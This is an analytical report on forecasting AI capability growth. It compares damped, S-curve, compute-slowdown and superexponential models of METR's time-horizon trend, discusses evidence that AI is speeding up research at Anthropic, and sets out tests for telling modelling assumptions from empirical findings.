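The competition series also behave very differently from METR's time horizon. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that simple exponential smoothing was the most accurate method in the first competition. Apart from seasonal swings, that method forecasts no change. At METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, a forecast of no change would be too low by a factor of 3.4 after one year.

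The closest match to AI capability data is probably a group of 20 yearly series that Gardner and McKenzie examined separately, most of which had strong trends. The fitted trend was damped (φ below 1) in only about a fifth of them, and damping made almost no difference to average accuracy. The improvement in accuracy came from quarterly and monthly series with erratic trends, where the fitted trend was damped more than 70% of the time. The yearly M3 series support damping a little more. By Gardner and McKenzie's later counts, some form of damping fitted best in 57 to 71% of them, depending on the starting values.

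Damping a strong trend can make forecasts too low. FORSYS, a commercial system that damped every series, produced forecasts well below the actual figures when the trend was strong. Gardner, who has championed the damped trend for most of his career, agrees that this may happen.

Fitting φ to METR's horizons on the log scale would probably give a value close to 1, since the points lie near a straight line and the recent ones tend to be above it. The competition record therefore supports estimating φ from the data, but gives much less support to setting it by hand to a value that sounds prudent, such as 0.9.

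There is also a tradition of damping by judgment. J. Scott Armstrong, a pioneer of forecasting research, advised forecasters to be conservative, and he and his colleagues Green and Graefe turned this advice into a checklist in 2015. According to Gardner, it recommends damping in four situations:

- The series is variable or unstable. METR's long-run trend is neither.
- The trend runs against known causes. The money and effort going into AI push capability in the same direction as the trend, at least for now.
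- The forecast reaches further ahead than the history reaches back. This would catch someone who starts the trend in 2024 and extends it to 2030, but not someone who starts it in 2019 and looks two years ahead.
- The short-term and long-term trends point in different directions. Both AI trends point up, so strictly the rule does not apply, but a cautious forecaster might still pull the 89-day doubling time since 2024 towards the long-run figure of 207 days.

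Gardner accepts only the first of these without reservation. He finds the third too cautious because he regularly has to forecast airlines' frequent-flyer redemptions over periods longer than the relevant history, often with strong reasons to expect growth. He objects to the fourth because every lasting change in a long-term trend begins as a short-term departure from it. This objection applies well to AI, where forecasters disagree about whether the faster pace since 2024 is temporary or the new trend.

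The best evidence for conservatism may come from forecasts of technology. Gardner cites *Megamistakes*, a 1989 book in which Steven Schnaars reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Schnaars found that most of the errors were overestimates, and that the largest errors came from forecasts of accelerating growth. But he looked mainly at whether people would buy things, and a technology can improve as fast as predicted while selling less than predicted.

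### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's own data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic S-curve:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

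γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the curve's steepness and the date of its inflection point. The estimated inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had tried a similar curve and placed the inflection point far in the future.

A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. METR estimated a time horizon of 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. If the inflection point were there, the ceiling would be around four hours, which later models have passed.

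Ge and colleagues also propose a more elaborate model, in which capability comes from two technologies. One is the base model, and the other is the extra training that turns it into a reasoning model:

horizon = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Both b (base) and r (reasoning) follow their own S-curves, and r counts only for models that reason. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning adds more to a better base model. In the fitted version, the base curve reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, base models began to level off just as reasoning took over, and the combination looked like a single exponential. Any further growth would need another breakthrough of the same size. Ge and colleagues leave it to other researchers to judge whether one is likely.

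They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of several S-curves that turn at evenly spaced dates. Growth continues until the last curve turns, then stops. But the growth rate falls each time a curve levels off, so on the log scale the trend can only slow. METR's estimates since 2024, however, show it speeding up. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because reasoning arrives partway through as a new factor, but the theorem does not cover that case.

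Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and METR's horizons. The square root gives the size of a typical gap, which must be in minutes because a gap of 18 hours would be larger than any horizon in the data.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
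| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve fits the data much better than the other curves, but that is weak evidence about the future. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they scored every curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it, because with only 15 they had none to spare for testing. Makridakis and colleagues describe the belief that the best-fitting model will also forecast best as one of the faulty assumptions that misled their field.

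The scoring also favours the S-curve. A 20% error is 0.4 seconds for GPT-2's 2-second horizon but 22 minutes for o3's, and because the errors are squared, the o3 error counts about 11 million times as much. To score well, the single S-curve therefore has to fit the newest models closely, while its fit to the early ones hardly matters. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where both errors count equally, so that fit was not optimised for this measure. The claim that growth had already begun to slow also depends heavily on the only three of the 15 models released after the supposed inflection point (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max).

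In the last row of the table, the model with two exponentials has an error more than eight times as large as that of METR's single exponential. This is odd because the model with two exponentials turns into a single exponential if γ₂ is close to zero, so it could not have done worse had Ge and colleagues fitted both to minimise the same error. They fitted their two-part models to success and failure on individual tasks instead, and they warn that differences like this make the comparison unfair. Some of the gaps in the table must therefore come from how they fitted the curves rather than from the curves' shapes.

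Ge and colleagues still achieve their stated aim of showing that exponential forecasts are fragile. They say they are not offering a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible, but their two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. S-curve forecasts are just as fragile, however. Two S-curve models of the same 15 horizons put the final turning point a year apart.

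### Slower growth in computing power

Alexander asks anyone who predicts a slowdown to present a model of data centres and algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They begin with two trends that were close to exponential up to 2025: METR's time horizon and the computing power (compute) that OpenAI used for research and development.

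In their model, the time horizon depends on A × C. C is the compute that goes into training, and A measures how far good algorithms stretch it, so doubling A is as useful as doubling C. Developers improve A by running experiments, which take compute of their own, E:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. With β above zero, ideas get harder to find, and a fixed amount of experimental compute buys less and less growth. The growth rate can hold steady only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Slower compute growth therefore hurts twice, once through training and once through algorithms. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total compute, then

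growth rate of the horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since both growth rates were constant in the past, ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14.

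The two trends alone can't show that compute drives the horizon, because any two exponentials look proportional. Whitfill and colleagues looked for separate evidence in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. They fitted a common slope on log scales to 30 data points, mostly with horizons inferred from benchmark scores. It explained 91% of the variation within each group of points, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on an inefficient amount of data for their size. They estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would give about 2.8 times the horizon. They do not consider this decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line shows some sign of flattening at the top.

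The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. Compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. With this slowdown, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

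Harder milestones are delayed more because a slowdown affects only the doublings remaining when it starts. If the growth rate halves, a milestone two doublings away slips by two of the old doubling times, and one six doublings away slips by six. The argument therefore matters less if progress is fast now. METR's trends since 2023 and since 2024 both reach a one-month horizon during 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The four-year delay applies to forecasts that extend the slower trend from 2019.

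In the resulting forecast, unlike the other two, growth settles at a lower rate, with no ceiling. In the illustration that starts at 12 hours, keeping the four-month doubling time for one year and then halving the growth rate gives about 272 hours after two years.

The model leaves out researchers and assumes that algorithms improve only through experimental compute, so AI systems that do research cannot speed up progress in it unless compute grows too. Whitfill and colleagues say that this rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. They also tested a version in which human researchers contribute, where halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version assumes a research staff that grows about 1.6-fold a year, and a workforce of AI researchers could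 grow much faster. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, leaving out researchers is the weakest part of the model.

### Estimates that hold AI at its present level

The most extreme form of dampening is to assume that AI will not learn to do anything new. Few people would make this forecast openly, but an economic estimate can include it implicitly through the data it uses. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), published by Epoch AI, finds this assumption in an influential 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years.

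Erdil reconstructs the calculation from four numbers. Large language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the US, weighted by wages. Automation would pay for itself in about 23% of those, a share that comes from a study of computer vision. On the tasks that firms do automate, they would save about 30% of labour costs, and labour makes up about half of total costs, so the total saving is about 15%. Cutting costs by 15% raises productivity on those tasks by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. The overall gain is therefore

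0.20 × 0.23 × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%

which is close to Acemoglu's figure.

The first two numbers describe which tasks AI could do, and do profitably, at about the time of the studies, but the calculation applies them to a whole decade. If both shares doubled, the gain would be four times as large, about 3.2%, even if the saving on each task stayed the same.

Erdil considers 0.8% a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to better versions of today's language models. But he expects AI to take on many tasks that current systems can't do, as it has before. He reproduces a table of important AI capabilities that Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, published in 2016, which doesn't include programming, mathematics, question answering or image generation. An economist who had used that table to estimate AI's effects in 2025 would have left out most of what people now use AI for.

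His criticism does not show that the true figure is large. Firms may adopt AI slowly, and the new tasks may be worth little. Acemoglu's number also sensibly answers the narrower question of how much firms would gain by using roughly the AI they already have wherever it pays. As a ten-year forecast, though, it sets φ to zero for the range of tasks AI can do. The studies behind it measured that range at a single point in time, so they provide no evidence for that choice.

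## The case for expecting acceleration

Some forecasters think that even an undamped forecast is too slow. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters for the accompanying timelines model.

In their model, growth speeds up for two reasons. Each further doubling of the time horizon may take less research than the one before, and AI may do more of the research, so labs complete more of it each month. Either could be true without the other, since the first is about the tasks and the second is about the labs.

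### The arithmetic of a shrinking doubling time

In the superexponential version of the AI 2027 model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes a time T, the second takes 0.9T and the third 0.81T. Adding these up, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches 10T but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the first interval. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

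Written as a curve over time t, starting from a horizon h₀, this is

h = h₀ × (1 − t/(10T))^(−6.58)

where −6.58 is log 2 divided by log 0.9. The bracket reaches zero at 10T, and after that the formula gives nonsense. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, put 2030 into the AI 2027 version and got a complex number.

As an illustration, the table shows how a 16-hour horizon grows if its first doubling takes four months. A working year here is 12 months of 167 hours.

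| Each doubling takes | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a one-year horizon | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 13.5 months | 27.9 months | never |
| 5% less | 12.7 months | 24.0 months | 80 months |
| 10% less | 12.0 months | 20.8 months | 40 months |
| 20% less | 10.6 months | 15.8 months | 20 months |

The choice of percentage barely affects when the horizon reaches one month, but it determines whether the horizon becomes infinite in under two years or never does.

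Acceleration is also hard to estimate from past models. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 16 hours takes about 3.1 doublings. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would shorten by only 28% over that range. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed with intervals as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve fitted their 12 models poorly, but the AI 2027 curve bends much more gently than a plain hyperbola.

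### Why longer tasks might get easier

The AI Futures Project's main argument starts from METR's practice of measuring tasks by how long they take people. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length might never reach a length at which its success rate falls to 50%, or to the 80% that AI 2027 used, and its horizon would then be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers can build such an AI with finite computing power and algorithmic progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues made much the same argument when they introduced the measure.

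Whether a superhuman AI would really have an infinite horizon depends on how its success rate changes as tasks get longer. If the rate keeps falling, even from a very high starting point, it will eventually cross 80%. Lifland thinks it more likely that the rate would rise, or level off above 80%. He imagines human programmers sped up a hundredfold, who could attempt a task 100 times in the time a normal programmer needs for one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the programmers can recognise a success, their chance of at least one is

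1 − (1 − p)^100

which passes 80% once p is above about 1.6%. The attempts have to be independent, however, and someone who lacks the skill for a task will probably fail in the same way each time.

titotal doubts that infinite horizons make sense at all, because a thousand-year horizon would already mean finishing work that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years. But even if the horizon does become infinite one day, the argument doesn't tell a forecaster when growth starts to speed up. Lifland accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that day, though he expects the acceleration to show earlier.

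His second argument is that longer tasks require different skills. He suggests that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and catching mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once. titotal expects the opposite for language models because they learn from examples, and the internet has plenty of tutorials for week-long jobs but very few for year-long ones.

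Lifland's intuition from programming is that substantial acceleration begins somewhere between task lengths of weeks and months. METR's reliable measurements in May 2026 did not cover tasks that long. He considers his intuition weak evidence, but says there is little other evidence.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025, directed mainly at how little supported its curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had given the superexponential option a weight of about 45%. One of their reasons was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company finishes two models 24 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The releases are only 18 months apart, so progress appears to be a third faster than it was. Lifland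 agreed to drop the argument.

The second complaint was about the model's sensitivity to its inputs. The model varied most of its inputs at random to represent uncertainty, but fixed the 10% reduction, one of the inputs that mattered most. The starting horizon had no effect on the date when the horizon becomes infinite, which depends only on the first doubling time and the reduction. A starting horizon of one nanosecond would give the same date as one of 15 minutes.

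The AI Futures Project replied that the starting horizon shouldn't be changed without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, a system with a shorter horizon must have a longer doubling time. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a system's next doubling takes T. A system four doublings further back would need 1.52T for its next doubling and would reach an infinite horizon 5.24T later, which is exactly the time those four doublings take. This answers the nanosecond example, but the predicted date still depends on the size of the reduction.

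titotal also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's horizons. Both bent upwards and they fitted about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other had a horizon of a few months at that point. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. It also accepted that its thinking on superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but concluded that it should have given the idea more weight, because of the arguments about infinite horizons and planning.

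The critic titotal considers a model this weakly supported a poor basis for life decisions. The AI Futures Project replied that people have to make those decisions anyway. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school relies on some view of when AI will transform the job market, and intuition combined with an explicit model is better than intuition alone. Other people can also find the mistakes in an explicit model. Fixing the mistakes found by titotal and Peter Johnson, another critic, and making a few smaller improvements moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The project defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The probability of getting one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

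That is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't support any particular reduction. The project's successor, the AI Futures Model, put fully automated coding about three to five years later than the original AI 2027 model had, mostly because it modelled AI research differently. The forecasters say these modelling changes shifted their views more than the new evidence did. The new model still shrinks each successive doubling, with a median reduction of 8%, but the reduction now applies to the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that a doubling takes. METR said in January 2026 that the new model is highly sensitive to a parameter on which there is little data.

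### When AI speeds up AI research

The second reason to expect acceleration is that AI speeds up AI research. The speedup is expressed as a multiplier, the speed of research with AI divided by its speed without AI. With a multiplier of 1.1, a month of work produces what would otherwise take 1.1 months. Better AI raises the multiplier, which brings better AI sooner. AI 2027 included this feedback even in the "exponential" version of its curve, so that version also grew superexponentially over calendar time.

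The forecast depends on the path the multiplier takes between today's value and a future one. Lifland put the multiplier at about 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 once superhuman coders exist. The original code interpolated between the two on a log scale, so the multiplier halfway there was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. When titotal ran the same formula backwards to 2022, the multiplier came out at about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives a halfway value of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87, and prevents the multiplier from falling below 1. Correcting this error alone delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about nine months.

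A multiplier above 1 doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because the remaining research may get harder. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon makes research s times as fast, and the next doubling takes c times as much research as the last. Each doubling time is then c/s times the one before. If s is 1.1 and c is 1, doubling times shrink by about 9% each time, much as in AI 2027. But if c is 1.2, they grow by about 9%, even though AI is making researchers faster throughout. Leaving aside growth in computing power and staff, doubling times keep shrinking only if s is larger than c.

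Supporters of the acceleration argument don't claim to know which is larger. In the AI Futures Model, the answer depends mainly on whether AI systems gain research taste (the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments) faster than good ideas become hard to find. In some of its simulations, AI goes from fully automating research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades until more computing power is available. Lifland gives a 30% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

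### Measuring the speed-up

Early experimental evidence counted against the idea that AI speeds up even ordinary programming. METR ran trials in which experienced open-source developers worked with or without AI. In early 2025, tasks took them 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). For a later round, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although both intervals included no effect. METR thinks the gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks that selection kept out of the experiment.

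People who use AI report far larger gains. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, Anthropic employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with its most capable internal model as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not translate into an equal gain for the company, Infobae reported. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

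A calculation from the amount of code gives a more modest figure. In a July note, METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in the average code output of Anthropic's contributors. Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, since researchers also do other work and since cheap code tempts them to write more of it. The overall gain for a researcher, U, is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

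Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before they had AI, g is how much faster AI makes each hour of coding, and σ measures how easily code can stand in for other work. Nobody observes g directly, but the rise in code output, M, pins it down through

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Suppose that coding used to take 30% of a researcher's time and that M is 8. U is then about 1.8 if σ is 0.5, and about 1.9 if σ is 1 or 2, even though the coding speed-up g falls from 36 to less than 4 as σ rises from 0.5 to 2. U changes little because two effects happen to offset each other. When substitution is easier, a given coding speed-up raises U more, but g is smaller because more of the extra code comes from researchers shifting their time to coding. The two effects cancel almost exactly when M is close to e², or about 7.4.

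The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally and that extra code is as useful as the old code. Making researchers 1.9 times as productive also won't make AI progress 1.9 times as fast if a shortage of chips delays experiments.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether progress itself had sped up. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic provided tokens for the work, but METR took no payment.

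METR's main conclusion is a judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3, as thezvi quotes the report. The 1.9-fold estimate comes only from Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI, and the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty only within the chosen analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a small news site, other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

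Anthropic earlier published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Only a few such models are included, and they finished training between July and October.

The shape of the speed-up is also debatable. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump in capability at Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fit the points quite well. A steeper slope could continue, whereas a jump from a larger model might not happen again. dprkay accepts that METR's assessment rules out a jump with no change in slope.

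METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure how much AI contributed, and it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions.

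METR's report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted parts of it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

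The findings still surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

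### Projecting the speed-up forward

These results bear on only one of the two arguments for acceleration. The AI Futures Project expects the Epoch index to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and to bend upwards over time only if AI speeds up research. A steeper index is therefore evidence that research has become more productive, but not that going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That claim still rests on the definition of the horizon and on intuitions about planning.

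Even the research speed-up has been measured only at capability levels that Anthropic has already reached. dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's graph as about 29 index points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15. If AI's contribution is temporary and growth returns to the old rate, the index will rise about 31 points over the next two years. It will rise 58 points at the new rate, and about 118 if the rate keeps multiplying by 1.9 every year. thezvi's naive extrapolation, in which full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its own successors) may be less than a year away, also assumes that the acceleration continues.

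METR considers still faster acceleration a significant risk. But Naam contrasts the AI 2027 forecasts with workplace data that suggests slower gains on real research. Forecasters who project 118 points and those who project 31 are both making an assumption about how research will go at capability levels no lab has reached.

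## How to tell a modelling assumption from an empirical finding

A number in a forecast is an empirical finding if different data would have produced a different number. It is an assumption if the forecaster would have used it whatever the data were. Most forecasts contain both, and a reader can ask five questions to separate them:

- Did the forecaster estimate the number or set it by hand?
- If the forecaster estimated it, did the data move it from its starting value?
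- Do other curves fit the data equally well but forecast something different?
- Would a forecaster have made the same choice at an earlier date, and would it have worked?
- Does a mechanism imply the number, using inputs that somebody measured separately?

No single answer settles the matter, and an assumption that fails all five tests may still turn out to be true.

### Was it estimated or set by hand?

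The damping parameter φ is an estimate if a computer fits it to past sales, but an assumption if a forecaster picks 0.9 because it seems prudent. The 10% by which AI 2027 shortened each doubling is also an assumption.

The constant-rate forecast is part finding and part assumption. Kwa and colleagues estimated the 207-day doubling time, but the exponential form requires the rate to be constant. They had some evidence for that form, since the two alternatives they tried fitted poorly. The method also could not have created the exponential trend, because it doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons. Fithian calls the exponential growth "entirely empirical" for this reason. That applies to the models METR has measured, but extending the trend past the newest one is still an assumption.

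Numbers set by hand can also go unnoticed in software. Until March 2026, METR's program penalised steep success curves when it fitted each model's horizon, and METR had set the strength of the penalty by hand instead of estimating it. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it probably made progress look slightly faster. METR called this a mistake, and fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

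The choice of curve can have similar effects. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there force the fit to be shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

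### Did the data move it?

A computer can produce an estimate of a parameter even when the data contain no information about it. In a Bayesian analysis, the forecaster starts with a prior, a set of plausible values with a weight on each. The computer then uses the data to update the weights, and the result is called the posterior. If the posterior looks the same as the prior, the data contained no information about that parameter.

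The statistician Jonas Moss found an example in METR's data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Ability follows a curve over time, and each AI model can deviate from it.

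Moss fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, as the horizon does in AI 2027. The posterior for that date barely moved from the prior, so any date estimated by fitting this curve to the same data would mostly reflect the forecaster's prior.

Moss also fitted a power law, whose exponent determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. The data did shift this parameter, and the posterior favoured speeding up. This is evidence against growth that has been slowing all along, but not against growth that slows later.

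Moss let AI coding tools choose the priors and didn't check how much other priors would change the results. Moss doesn't expect the choice to matter much because there is so much data. That is reasonable when estimating the difficulty of a task that many AI models have attempted, but less so for the shape of the trend, which depends on only a couple of dozen AI models.

Forecasters who don't use priors can run a similar check. If a program searches for a ceiling of up to 100 hours and returns 100, they can raise the limit to 1,000. If the program then returns 1,000, the ceiling came from the search limit rather than the data.

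### Do rival curves fit equally well?

Moss's main result is that four curves for ability over time predicted the task results about equally well but reach long horizons at very different dates. The linear curve gives the horizon a constant doubling time (about 4.3 months), the quadratic one speeds up, the power law can do either, and the saturating one levels off.

| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
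|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss included the 125-year horizon because the AI Futures Project associates it with fully automated coding. The linear and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year one. For both horizons, the quadratic curve's central date is earlier than the whole linear interval, because each interval leaves out the uncertainty about which curve is right. King and Zeng warned about this kind of model dependence.

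These dates are not comparable with the earlier ones in this report, because Moss seems to use a calendar month of about 730 hours. If the month were 167 working hours, the linear trend would have been under one hour in December 2025, when METR's estimates for leading models were already around five hours.

Moss compared the four curves using leave-one-out prediction, which predicts each result from all the others. Each curve's score is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities of the actual results. The four scores were within about 6 points of one another.

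Predicting a single missing result for a model such as GPT-5 is a weak test of the trend. The model's other results already show how capable it is, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out the newest AI models entirely would be a harder test.

METR staff replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit those years well. They guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss then added the older data, and the scores narrowed to within about 3 points of each other.

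The older data have a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a single smooth curve doesn't fit well. Moss thinks a line with a break in it looks better on METR's original graph than a plain line, but did not fit one, so the comparison leaves out a serious candidate.

Moss also claimed that METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long. For the latest AI model in the analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss's model gave about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. For a task of average difficulty for its length, it gave about 110 minutes.

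METR staff answered that their method is closer to the random-task version, since it fits all the tasks of each length together. Moss then withdrew the claim that it measured the other version. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. One likely reason is that Moss treated every human time as known, although METR had only estimated some of them. The statistician says people have completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions.

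Data can sometimes decide between rival curves. METR compared several ways of relating success to task length by predicting results on groups of tasks it had left out, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best. Fithian's flexible curve then predicted held-out data better than that one. Data could decide between these curves because the comparisons covered task lengths that METR had tested.

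### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons and got a ceiling. To see how little the early part of an S-curve reveals about its ceiling, take the logistic curve

horizon = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, where the horizon is half of K. Well before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and

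horizon ≈ K × e^(−r × t₀) × e^(r × t)

Well before its inflection point, a logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection time t₀ is approximately exponential. Data from this early period can determine r and the product K × e^(−r × t₀), but not K and t₀ separately, because doubling the ceiling while moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the product unchanged.

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and had been doubling every four months. An S-curve that fits this history could have a ceiling of 256 hours and an inflection point in September 2027, a ceiling of 512 hours and an inflection point in January 2028, or a ceiling of 4,096 hours and an inflection point in January 2029. Up to May 2026, all three curves stay within about 6% of the same exponential.

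The logistic curve diverges slowly from the exponential at first. It equals the exponential divided by 1 + e^(r(t − t₀)), which gives the first three columns of this table.

| Date | Time before the inflection point, if the horizon doubles every four months | Logistic curve is below the exponential by | Independent models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ − 3/r | 17 months | 5% | about 200 |
| t₀ − 2/r | 12 months | 12% | about 30 |
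| t₀ − 1/r | 6 months | 27% | about 5 |
| t₀ | 0 | 50% | 1 |

METR says the uncertainty in a single model's horizon is often a factor of two in both directions. The gap between the curves is no larger than that, even at the inflection point. If the errors were independent, averaging the logarithms of n models' horizons would reduce the factor to 2^(1/√n), which is 1.4 for four models and 1.2 for sixteen. The last column shows the number of models needed to make the error as small as the gap.

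Those numbers are optimistic. The forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data, so a slightly slower exponential could account for part of the bend. The errors also aren't independent, because the AI models all attempt the same tasks, and METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty.

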